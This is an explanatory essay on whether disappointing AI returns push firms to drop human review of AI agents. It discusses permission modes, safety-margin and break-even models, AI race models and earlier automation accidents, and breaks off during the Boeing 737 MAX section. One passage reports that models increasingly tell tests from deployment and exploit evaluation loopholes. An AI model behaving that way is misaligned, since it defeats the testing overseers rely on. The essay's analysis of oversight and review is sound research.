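# Commercial pressure to sell AI autonomy and its effect on safety margins

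## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

An AI agent carries out multistep tasks by using tools, for example to run commands, send messages or make payments. Its autonomy is how much it may do before a person has to approve or check it. Companies sell agents partly on the promise that they need little supervision, and critics suspect that commercial need, more than test results, determines how much supervision they get. *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, a Scientific American article published before OpenAI released its Operator agent in early 2025, raised an early version of this concern. It reported that developers were promoting agents under pressure to show returns on multibillion-dollar investments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the magazine that there was "a real conflict of interest" between making money and protecting the public.

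The full claim is that disappointing returns on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and agents, lead firms to give AI systems autonomy before testing supports it.

### One agent, three settings

A coding agent that fixes a fault in a company's software reads the code, edits a few files, runs the tests, perhaps installs a package from the internet, and uploads the result for colleagues to use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can do this work under several settings. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, in Manual mode the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place and blocks the risky ones; the agent then tries another approach or asks the user. In bypassPermissions mode, the agent almost never asks. OpenAI documented a similar range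 of settings for its coding agent, Codex, in spring 2026. Codex could ask before any command outside a trusted set, ask only when the work had to leave a sandbox (a closed-off part of the computer), or never ask.

The underlying model can be identical under all three settings, so Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. An agent that performs well on benchmarks still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They grade autonomy by the user's remaining role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, repeats the distinction, and *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) ties the permitted level to how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept. Bengio, Clare and colleagues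 (2026) do not separate the two in the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*, which defines an agent as pursuing goals "with little to no human oversight". That definition makes every agent autonomous, so it cannot be used to ask why a firm removed the oversight.

A product's default settings determine how it behaves for anyone who never changes them. When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* appeared in March 2026, the default still required approval for every file write and every command. Anthropic considered that safe, but users couldn't start a large task and leave it running unattended. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would use auto mode from August 14. The switch required no new model, and it reduced human review, in which a person checks an agent's action before it takes effect,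 for every customer on those plans who had not chosen otherwise.

### The safety margin and premature autonomy

Whether a change like this is sound or reckless depends on what the firm knew when it made it. The safety margin measures this by dividing the highest failure rate at which dropping review is still worthwhile by the highest failure rate that testing has not ruled out. The first rate depends on what review costs, how many failures it catches and how much damage a failure does. The second depends on how many tests the firm ran and how closely they resembled real work. If the margin is below 1, the evidence does not support dropping review.

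Suppose a company could safely drop review if no more than one task in 1,000 went badly wrong. Its testers run 300 tasks and see no serious failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 100. The margin is then 0.1. The company would need roughly 3,000 clean tasks to raise it to 1.

The safety margin also depends on whose losses are counted. Bengio and colleagues point out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so companies may have too little incentive to reduce them. The share of harm borne is the fraction of the loss from an agent's failure that falls on the firm that set the agent's level of autonomy. When that share is small, the firm's own margin can be above 1 while the margin for everyone affected is below 1. The firm's own margin helps explain its conduct, but judging safety requires counting everyone's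 losses.

Autonomy is premature if a firm grants it while the safety margin is below 1, whether or not an accident follows. The judgment depends on the evidence available on the day of the decision. Granting an agent autonomy may have been too risky even if it then runs for a year without trouble, and an agent may delete a database in its first week despite having passed every test that anyone could reasonably have asked for.

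*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) shows why a good outcome is weak evidence of safety. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, engineers had documented erosion in the seals of its booster rockets, but each flight that survived made the next one easier to approve. Each task an AI completes without incident is still some evidence, because it adds a trial. But it supports wider autonomy only for similar tasks, and only if someone also records the near misses, which at NASA were evidence of danger.

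Nobody can yet estimate the ratio very precisely. Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours, and that benchmark results do not reliably predict behaviour in use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that most companies deploying agents cannot afford reliable test coverage of multi-step behaviour. Some simpler questions can be answered, such as whether anyone tested the kind of action the agent may now take alone, and whether the firm had the results before it changed the setting.

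If Mitchell and colleagues are right about cost, margins below 1 may be common wherever failures are expensive, even at firms pleased with their returns. Finding premature autonomy would then be weak evidence about its cause.

### Whose returns are weak

People use "weak returns" for two different problems. The first is a weak buyer's return, which means a company that paid to use AI has gained little profit from it after costs. Pressure to show a return is easier to document than a poor return. ITPro's *It's make-or-break for AI agents in 2026* cites research by the software vendor Dataiku in which 85% of UK chief information officers felt more of this pressure from their boards than in 2024.

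The problem for companies that sell AI is that their spending exceeds their revenue. *Who Will Make Money on AI* describes firms from chip and data-centre companies to application makers as still exploring how to become profitable. *Big AI Isn't Just Lobbying Washington, It's Joining It*, from the advocacy group AI Now Institute, accuses AI companies of "pushing out shiny objects to detract from the business reality".

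A seller's revenue, meaning what an AI company is paid for models and agents, can grow while buyers' returns stay flat. Under usage-based pricing, which charges by the amount of computation or text an agent uses, a long unsupervised run can bring in more than a short one whether or not the customer profits. Buyers also decide only which approvals their own staff may skip, while a seller sets the default for all its customers. Evidence that buyers are disappointed does not explain why a seller changed a default, unless the seller feared losing them.

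### The four links

The claim is a chain, and for any given firm it fails if one link fails.

1. Disappointment: returns fall short of what the firm expected.
2. Expectation: the firm expects more autonomy to improve them.
3. Grant: the firm gives its agents more autonomy.
4. Overreach: the grant goes beyond what testing supports.

Testing whether disappointing returns led a firm to widen AI autonomy requires knowing what the returns were measured against and when they fell short. Accounts or internal targets would confirm the disappointment if they showed that profit or revenue from AI was below plan before the firm widened autonomy. If the firm was meeting its targets at the time, disappointment would not explain the decision.

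Business cases, sales pitches and prices contain evidence of what people expect from autonomous AI. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, summarised the pitch to companies as agents that write and ship code overnight and clear backlogs while staff sleep. Agents cannot work this way if someone has to approve each step. A pitch is evidence of what sellers want buyers to believe, so evidence of what a buyer's managers believed has to come from the buyer.

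This link does not hold if firms respond to poor returns by cutting back on agents or by keeping them on short tasks that people check. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents* argues that the economics favour this response. In its original model, an agent has a constant chance of failing in each unit of time, so the cost of one successful result rises exponentially with the length of the task, while the cost of a human worker rises only in proportion. An agent that succeeds half the time on a one-hour task would succeed one time in four on a two-hour task and one time in 16 on a four-hour task. Under an alternative failure curve, the cost still rises, but less steeply. How much this limits firms depends on how long a task agents can handle, and Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

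Commercial strategy can also favour caution. *Who Will Make Money on AI* allows that some strategies may raise customers' demand for safety. A seller whose customers demand more safety has a business reason to keep review in place.

The grant of autonomy is the easiest link to observe from outside. A new default, a wider permission or a fall in the share of actions that people check would confirm it. Advertising would not, since many products labelled agentic are not. ITPro reports a claim by the research firm Gartner that only 130 of the thousands of products on the market are authentic agentic AI services. An organisation may also grant autonomy without anyone deciding to. Barkett and colleagues contrast managers who knowingly trade safety for profit with organisations that drift, where each small exception makes the next one look normal. Commercial pressure can cause either, but drift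 is unlikely to leave a written record of the reason.

Whether a firm overreached can only be judged against the test results it held at the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers a usable standard, which is that developers should relax approval requirements on the basis of demonstrated performance, so that wider autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". If a firm can show such data, gathered before it widened autonomy and good enough to put the margin above 1, the claimed link between commercial pressure and reduced safety margins does not hold in its case.

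The main argument against this link comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models. It found a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than users were giving them. If so, firms could give agents considerably more autonomy without exceeding their abilities. But part of the comparison uses an estimate by the evaluation group METR of the tasks that a model completes half the time. That estimate does not measure how much damage the model does when it fails, which a safety margin has to account for. Anthropic also cautions that METR's estimate and its own usage figures are not directly comparable.

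### Rival explanations

A firm with poor returns and an undertested agent may still have had other reasons to stop asking for approval.

Agents may have been given more autonomy because they improved. If tests showed the improvement, the safety margin rose and there is no overreach to explain. In that case, autonomy should widen after new models and new test results, regardless of the last quarter's financial figures. Anthropic found that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code grew smoothly across model releases in late 2025, and took this as a sign that capability was not the only cause.

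Users may want fewer interruptions. In the same study, experienced users let the agent run on full automatic approval about twice as often as new users did. They also interrupted it more often, so some of them had changed how they supervised it rather than stopped supervising. If so, the pressure for autonomy comes from users and should appear even where managers aren't worried about returns.

Human review may catch so little that dropping it would remove almost no protection. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, and that 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands slipped into their sessions, while the classifier caught 89%. These figures come from the seller, and the testers were not working on their own projects, but it is still plausible that human review is weak. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying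 close attention to what they approve, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) adds overtrust and declining skills. The less review catches, the higher the failure rate at which dropping it is still worthwhile, and so the larger the margin. Weak review is equally a reason to improve it, for example by reserving close scrutiny for changes to logins, encryption and infrastructure, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* proposes.

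Firms may also be racing their rivals, which they would do even if returns were excellent. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others were fast-tracking autonomous products after the success of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Racing is also a commercial pressure, so if it turned out to be the cause, that would support the broad idea that competition thins safety margins but count against the specific claim about disappointing returns.

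Several of these can be true of one decision. Anthropic justified its August change with safety results, but the same announcement also said that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models running for hours and that business users who adopt it ship about 25% more code changes. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement which reason was decisive. A better test would compare firms with similar agents, test results and competitors but different returns. If firms with disappointing returns drop review earlier, the claim gains support. If all the firms drop it at about the same time, returns are probably not the cause.

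### What each kind of evidence can reach

| Kind of evidence | Links it can reach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Economic models | How all four could fit together | Whether real firms behave this way |
| Investigations of earlier automation accidents | Expectation, grant, overreach | How often similar pressure ended without an accident |
| Cases where firms widened autonomy on evidence, or withdrew it | Grant, overreach | How typical these firms are |
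| Surveys of buyers | Disappointment, expectation, grant | What test results the buyers held |
| Sellers' accounts, prices and warnings to investors | Disappointment, expectation | Whether money decided a particular grant |
| Published deployment policies | Grant, overreach | Whether the firm followed its policy |
| Usage data and changes of default | Grant, part of overreach | Why the firm or the user made the change |
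| Incident reports | Grant, overreach | How many similar agents ran without an incident |

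## Economic models of when a firm drops human review

Reviewing an agent's work costs money on every task but prevents a loss on only a few. A firm that compares this cost with the losses prevented will drop review once failures are rare enough. A small model shows how rare they must be and where disappointing returns could change the answer.

### The break-even failure rate

Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one task, *p* the share of tasks on which the agent fails, *L* the loss from one failure and *d* the fraction of failures that a reviewer catches. Reviewing a task then prevents an expected loss of *d* × *p* × *L*. The firm's share of the harm is *s*, so it saves money by dropping review when

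*c* > *s* × *d* × *p* × *L*

while society as a whole gains only when

*c* > *d* × *p* × *L*.

Suppose a review costs $2 per task and catches half of all failures, each failure causes a $10,000 loss, and the firm bears 30% of that loss. Society breaks even on review at a failure rate of four in 10,000 tasks, and the firm breaks even at about 13 in 10,000. Between these two rates, dropping review saves the firm money but raises total losses by more than the review would have cost. If the agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, for example, review prevents $5 of expected loss per task, but only $1.50 of that would have fallen on the firm. The firm therefore drops the $2 review, and society loses a net $3 per task, or $3 million over a million tasks.

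This can happen even when a firm is careful and satisfied with its returns. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the same gap across a whole market, in which firms choose how many agents to run and how much to spend on checking them. In the model, as firms' liability approaches zero, their spending on checks falls towards the lowest feasible level. But running more agents also exposes a firm to more losses, which gives it more reason to check.

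In the simple model, the firm reviews either every task or none. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds the spread of errors, which can make it cheapest to review only some tasks. When unreviewed actions build on other unreviewed actions, the harm from each one rises with the share that nobody checks. Suppose the harm from an isolated action is 30% of the cost of reviewing it, and the factor for spreading is 1.5. The cheapest level of autonomy is then 78%, with a person checking the other 22% of actions. If errors did not spread, the cheapest choice would be to check nothing. Like the $2 review above, these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the formula from data.

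### How many clean tasks are enough

A firm has to infer its agent's failure rate from tests. If the agent fails at rate *p* and the tasks are independent, the chance of *n* tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After *n* tasks without a failure, a tester can rule out failure rates above about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a worse agent would have failed at least once in 19 out of 20 such runs.

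Society therefore needs 7,500 clean tasks to bring the bound down to 0.0004, while the firm needs 2,250 to bring it down to 0.00133. A firm that stops testing at 3,000 has ruled out rates above 0.001. Its own safety margin is 1.33, but the margin for everyone affected is 0.4. Extending review from 2,250 tasks to 7,500 would cost $10,500, slightly more than a single failure. At 100 tasks a day, it would also take more than seven weeks, a delay that matters more to some firms than the expense.

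The standard is hard to meet, even for a good agent. An agent whose true failure rate is 0.0002, half of what society can tolerate, has only a 22% chance of completing 7,500 tasks without a failure, and one failure during the run raises society's requirement to about 11,900 tasks. Requiring this much evidence would hold back many agents that are safe enough.

A firm that maximises expected profit would act on its average estimate of the failure rate, which is lower than the highest rate it has not ruled out. If it starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, its average estimate after 750 clean tasks is about 0.00133. Dropping review already looks worthwhile at that point, although the firm's safety margin is only one third. The firm therefore reaches premature autonomy through ordinary calculation, without any commercial pressure.

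The rule of three also assumes that the failure rate stays constant, that tasks are independent, that test tasks resemble real ones and that somebody notices every failure. All of these assumptions can fail for agents. If a tester makes 7,500 variants of 50 basic tasks, a flaw in the model will tend to show up in all the variants of a task or in none, so the run contains far fewer than 7,500 independent trials. An update to the underlying model can suddenly change the failure rate. In real use, attackers can pick the inputs most likely to cause a failure. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so an agent may behave better in a test than in deployment.

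A test record from ordinary reviewed work leaves out the failures that reviewers miss. If reviewers catch half of all failures and nobody checks afterwards, a clean record limits only the rate of failures they catch. Society would then need 15,000 clean tasks instead of 7,500 to put the same limit on the total failure rate.

Rare disasters are even harder to test for. Suppose one failure in 1,000 costs $10 million and the others cost $10,000. The $10 million failures roughly double the average loss per failure, which roughly halves the tolerable failure rate. At the failure rates discussed here, a test run of 7,500 tasks would almost certainly include no $10 million failures.

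### When review catches little

If reviewers catch only 5% of failures, society's tolerable failure rate rises to 0.004 and the firm's to 0.0133. If the agent fails twice in 1,000 tasks, a $2 review prevents $1 of expected loss, so dropping review is right for both the firm and society. From society's point of view, 750 tasks without a failure would be enough to justify dropping it. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic reported for its paid testers, society's tolerable rate would be about 0.0015.

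Catch rates are probably low in some settings. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants missed small but impactful errors when they checked the agent's work in the existing display, a long list of steps and summaries. If reviewers tend to miss the costly errors, even a respectable catch rate overstates the loss that review prevents. *READY or Not* (2026), a proposal for qualifying agents before companies deploy them, treats the success rate of review as something to measure or at least state as an assumption. It cites research showing that mandatory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers are unable to do the checking.

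The catch rate also depends on how the firm organises the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming a code change as a cost-benefit decision, in which shallow review is rational even for a reviewer who means to be careful if the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It cites experiments in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. This is a problem for the simple model, which holds *d* fixed. As an agent improves, reviewers see fewer failures and pay less attention, so *d* falls and review looks less worth its cost. A firm could therefore report a low catch rate that its own neglect of reviewers had caused.

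An agent can be unsafe to run even when human review is useless. An agent that fails twice in 1,000 tasks causes $20 of expected loss per unreviewed task, of which the firm bears $6. If each task is worth $10, the firm profits from the agent even though society would be better off without it.

### Where disappointing returns enter

The break-even condition does not include the value of the agent's work. In the earlier example, a reviewer catches half of all failures and the agent fails twice in 1,000 tasks. With review, the firm pays $2 for the check and expects to lose $3 to missed failures, a total of $5 per task. Without review, it expects to lose $6 per task.

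| Value of the agent's work per task | Profit with review | Profit without review | Firm's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 | Keep review |
| $5.50 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | Keep review |
| $4.00 | −$1.00 | −$2.00 | Cancel the project |

In the simplest version of the model, this firm never gains by dropping review, however low the value falls, so it responds to disappointing returns by ending projects. The claim about premature autonomy therefore holds only if poor returns also change something else.

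Poor returns may make delay more expensive. An agent that waits for approval finishes later, which may be costly for a firm that has promised savings by the end of the year. Suppose a review prevents $3 of the firm's own expected losses. If delay raises the full cost of the review from $2 to $4, the firm drops it. But when returns are poor because the agent's output is worth little, getting that output a day later also costs little.

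A shortage of cash has a similar effect, because the firm pays for reviews now and for failures later. Suppose the losses arrive a year after the review, and the firm is so short of cash that it values a dollar next year at 50 cents today. Preventing $3 of losses is then worth $1.50 to the firm, less than the $2 the review costs. Poor returns can cause such a shortage, though a large company with other profitable businesses may have a failing AI project without being short of cash.

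Limited liability, the legal rule that a company's owners can lose what they have invested but do not have to pay the company's remaining debts, can give owners a reason to drop human review. For example, suppose a firm owes $6 million at the end of the year. If it keeps review, it will have $5 million, so its creditors take everything and its owners get nothing. If it drops review, it saves $2 million but runs a 10% risk of an accident costing $30 million. Nine times in ten, the firm ends with $7 million and the owners keep $1 million. Otherwise they get nothing, the same as if the firm had kept review.

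Dropping review gains the owners $900,000 on average. It loses $1 million on average for the owners, creditors and accident victims together, because it saves $2 million but the expected cost of the accident is $3 million. If the firm had another $50 million in the bank, its owners would bear the whole cost of the accident and would keep review.

The argument applies to firms that are close to failure, or whose possible accidents are far larger than their assets. A start-up running payment agents for banks might fit the second description even in a good year. A cash-rich technology company with disappointing AI sales fits neither. Lenders can also demand safeguards before they lend, and managers may fear for their reputations even when the owners have nothing left to lose.

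Poor returns can lead one firm to cancel its AI agent and another to stop reviewing its agent's work. Theory does not show which response is more common, because that depends on firms' cash, debts and deadlines.

### Racing without disappointing returns

The models described so far cover a firm deciding alone. Race models add rivals and predict thin safety margins even when the expected rewards are enormous.

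*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. A successful winner receives 1, and everyone receives 0 after a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival receives 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

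When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams has an equal chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by μ, but it also risks causing a disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*e* × *n*), capped at 1. With two teams, full enmity (*e* = 1) and μ = 1, safety is 0.5 and a disaster happens half the time. With five teams and the same values, it happens 80% of the time. With two teams, μ = 1 and enmity of only 0.5, both teams choose complete safety.

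The risk increases when teams have more information. In the example with two teams and full enmity, it rises from 50% to 67% if teams learn their own capabilities. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

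This model does not include current returns. Low returns could still raise enmity if a company with little income from existing products would not survive coming second. A profitable company can also have high enmity, for example if it expects the winner to take the whole market.

Race models differ over who suffers from an accident. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume a disaster hits all firms equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, only the developer that ignored safety procedures risks losing what it has gained. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explores the extreme case in which both sides suffer the catastrophe whoever causes it. The size of the catastrophe then cancels out of each side's decision, which depends instead on the fear of being second. Most failures of commercial agents,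 such as a deleted database or a mistaken payment, are much closer to the case in which identifiable firms and customers bear the loss.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between three AI companies that each divide their computing power between serving customers, research on stronger models and safety. A catastrophe at any one company destroys the future value of all three, but a company that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize. In the model, racing companies pass through the most dangerous stretch of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint value, the same stretch would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

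Gan explains the difference by asking how much a month of delay must lower the cumulative hazard before a company will accept the delay. Under the common rule, 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for receiving profits later. A racing company requires 8.3 points. Of the extra 8 points, about 0.5 arise because each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates. The other 7.5 come from the chance to win the prize.

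That split depends on the order of the changes and the assumed chance of catastrophe. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in risk if it is done first, but only 39% if each company already has to count all the hazard it creates. The average of the two is 65%, but it falls to 44% when the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

The 18 months is also an input, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would move at that speed. The result shows how strong the incentive to win would have to be to explain such a race, but not whether it is that strong in reality.

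Gan's model leaves out revenue from current customers, so disappointing sales cannot make companies race faster. A smaller prize slows them down. When the prize is a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, the share of computing power that racing companies devote to research falls from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If poor returns convinced AI companies that there was less to win, they would become more cautious in this model.

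### Safety investment along the supply chain

Most companies that use agents buy the underlying model from someone else. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies this arrangement with one model provider and several competing firms that build on its model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then add safety training of their own before competing for customers. Accidents cost the firms money, and the provider gains from safety only because it can negotiate a higher fee for a safer model.

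Competition among the firms raises their investment in safety above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. An industry acting as one would ignore that gain because the rivals lose those sales. By Tsoy's formulas, when five firms sell moderately similar products, a reduction in one firm's accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to that firm as to the industry. This result conflicts with the idea that competition always reduces safety margins.

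The provider may invest too little in safety, because it bargains with each firm separately and captures only part of the benefit of its safety work. The firms would together be willing to pay more, but they can't do so when each negotiates separately. The provider also invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by the token.

Tsoy's model gives some support to the claim about weak returns. In it, firms invest less in safety when their market is smaller or when they face higher costs that safety work cannot reduce. Stronger competition can have the same effect by lowering profits. Because a firm pays for safety training once and recovers the cost over all its sales, a firm that sells less has less reason to invest in it.

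The firm pays for human review task by task, however, so low sales reduce its cost and its benefit together. Testing is more like training, because the firm pays for it in advance. A company that expects to run 5,000 tasks a year has little reason to pay for 7,500 tests first. Disappointing sales might therefore lower the safety margin by shrinking the test programme, even if nobody decides to take more risk.

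In this model, if a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees and safety investment stays the same. Investment depends on how much of the harm the supply chain bears as a whole. In the review model, a firm that bears 30% of a loss may still act as if it bore more when its supplier bears the other 70% and charges for it. The supplier's fees do not reflect that 70% if it falls on people outside the supply chain.

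Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and considers everyday errors that become less frequent with more training data. The model also assumes that no firm can use AI to drive its rivals out of the market. It does not support conclusions about rare accidents large enough to bankrupt a company.

### The value of waiting

Because a firm may not be able to undo the damage from dropping human review, it can benefit from waiting another month and deciding with more evidence. Economists call this benefit of keeping a choice open option value, and it can justify waiting even when dropping review now looks profitable on average.

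*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this idea to a whole economy. In its model, a new technology grows faster than the old one but may be harmful, and some of the industries that adopt it cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. The best policy is to adopt gradually at first and speed up later. In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is harmful, any disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries cannot switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 if the technology grows faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

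In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, private firms adopt the technology too early because they count only their own share of the damage. But they adopt later when its immediate gain is lower, because they give up less by waiting. The model therefore gives reason to expect premature adoption in general, but also to doubt that disappointing returns make it worse.

Their case for waiting depends on people learning about the danger whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed instead that some harms show up only in use. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 1 per period and has a 30% chance of also causing damage of 4. A one-period trial loses 0.2 on average, but it reveals whether the system is harmful. If it is not, the user gains another 1 in the next period. If a gain in the next period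 is worth 0.9 of a gain today, the 70% chance of that gain is worth 0.63, which makes the trial worth 0.43 overall.

The result depends on users being able to stop using a system that turns out to be harmful. If they couldn't, full adoption in the example would lose 0.38. Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, people who expect the technology to be beneficial should adopt it more slowly to learn about it, while more pessimistic people may still have reason to try it on a small scale.

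Companies can also run an agent on real work while people still approve its actions, an option that neither model includes. This produces much of the evidence that Gans values and keeps many failures from doing damage. The argument that a firm must grant autonomy to learn about it is therefore weaker for agents than for technologies that people can only adopt or reject. The argument still has some force where reviewers change what the agent does. When a reviewer blocks an action, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm, and an agent may make different mistakes on a long unsupervised run than on a series of short approved steps.

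A firm that accounts for option value would also widen an agent's autonomy in order of reversibility, starting with the actions that are easiest to undo. It would first let the agent act alone on drafts and backed-up files, and would require human approval longest for payments, deletions and messages to customers.

### Predictions that evidence can test

The mechanisms predict different behaviour, so records of who dropped review, when and for which tasks can help to separate them.

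| Mechanism | Which firms drop review early | When and for which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Others bear the harm | Firms that pay little after a failure, whatever their returns | Tasks on which failures mostly hurt outsiders |
| Costly delay or short cash | Firms with low reserves or promised savings | Before a funding round or budget decision, for tasks that review slows most |
| Limited liability | Firms close to insolvency | Even for tasks with very large possible losses |
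| Racing | Competing firms, including profitable ones | Soon after a rival's release |
| Better evidence | Firms that have tested most | After new test results, with reversible tasks first |

The rows on delay, cash and limited liability matter most for the claim about disappointing returns. Poor returns should predict earlier autonomy among firms short of money and have little or no effect among firms with ample reserves.

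The effects of competition and poor returns are easy to confuse, because a company that trails its rivals often misses its own targets too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human participants, reports in its title the effect we would expect from competition. Comparing firms that are profitable but behind with firms that are ahead but losing money would help separate the two explanations. If only the firms that are behind drop human review early, competition explains the pattern better than poor returns do.

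Researchers also need to count cancelled projects. The simplest model predicts that poor returns will end some projects, and a survey of agents still in use would miss them. Suppose 100 firms get poor returns from their agents, and 60 cancel them, 30 keep human review and 10 drop it. A quarter of the surviving projects would have lost review, although only a tenth of the firms with poor returns dropped it.

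## Accident investigations from earlier automation

Companies were shifting control from people to software long before language models could run commands. After some of the worst failures, investigators obtained emails, contracts and test results that outsiders seldom see. Their findings on Uber's self-driving test cars, Boeing's 737 MAX and Cruise's robotaxis let readers compare what each company knew with what it stood to gain.

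### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, had the car's sensor data and video, Uber's staff records and interviews with its operators. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a timeline of the last ten seconds before the crash.

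The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. Over the next four seconds, the software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software did not use her earlier positions, so it did not determine that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

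The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had designed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. It did not alert the operator when that second began. By the time the second ended, braking could not prevent the collision, and the design ruled out hard braking that would only make a collision less severe.

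Volvo's own emergency braking system was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving the car. Both companies told investigators that the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's path with its system switched on, assuming perfect sensors. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on. The problem could have been solved earlier, but the NTSB attributed the original choice to technical complexity rather than money.

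Uber had a clearer business reason for removing its second operator. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, after installing a tablet that made note-taking easier. Uber described the change to the NTSB as an operational decision that let it run more test cars. Fortune (2019) reported that the change came less than five months before the crash and that other developers, such as Cruise, used two people.

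Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017 to concentrate on development, so using one operator per car gained it more testing rather than more fares. The NTSB did not mention revenue targets or disappointing results in its findings.

Uber had reason to doubt that a lone operator would stay alert. Cameras in its cars filmed the operators. Supervisors rarely checked the footage, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The footage could also have shown whether operators paid less attention alone than in pairs. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

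The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. Other factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, but only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph.

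### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the 737 MAX for 18 months and received about 600,000 pages of records. In its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the committee found intense financial pressure to cut costs, keep to the schedule and avoid slowing the production line, and senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room.

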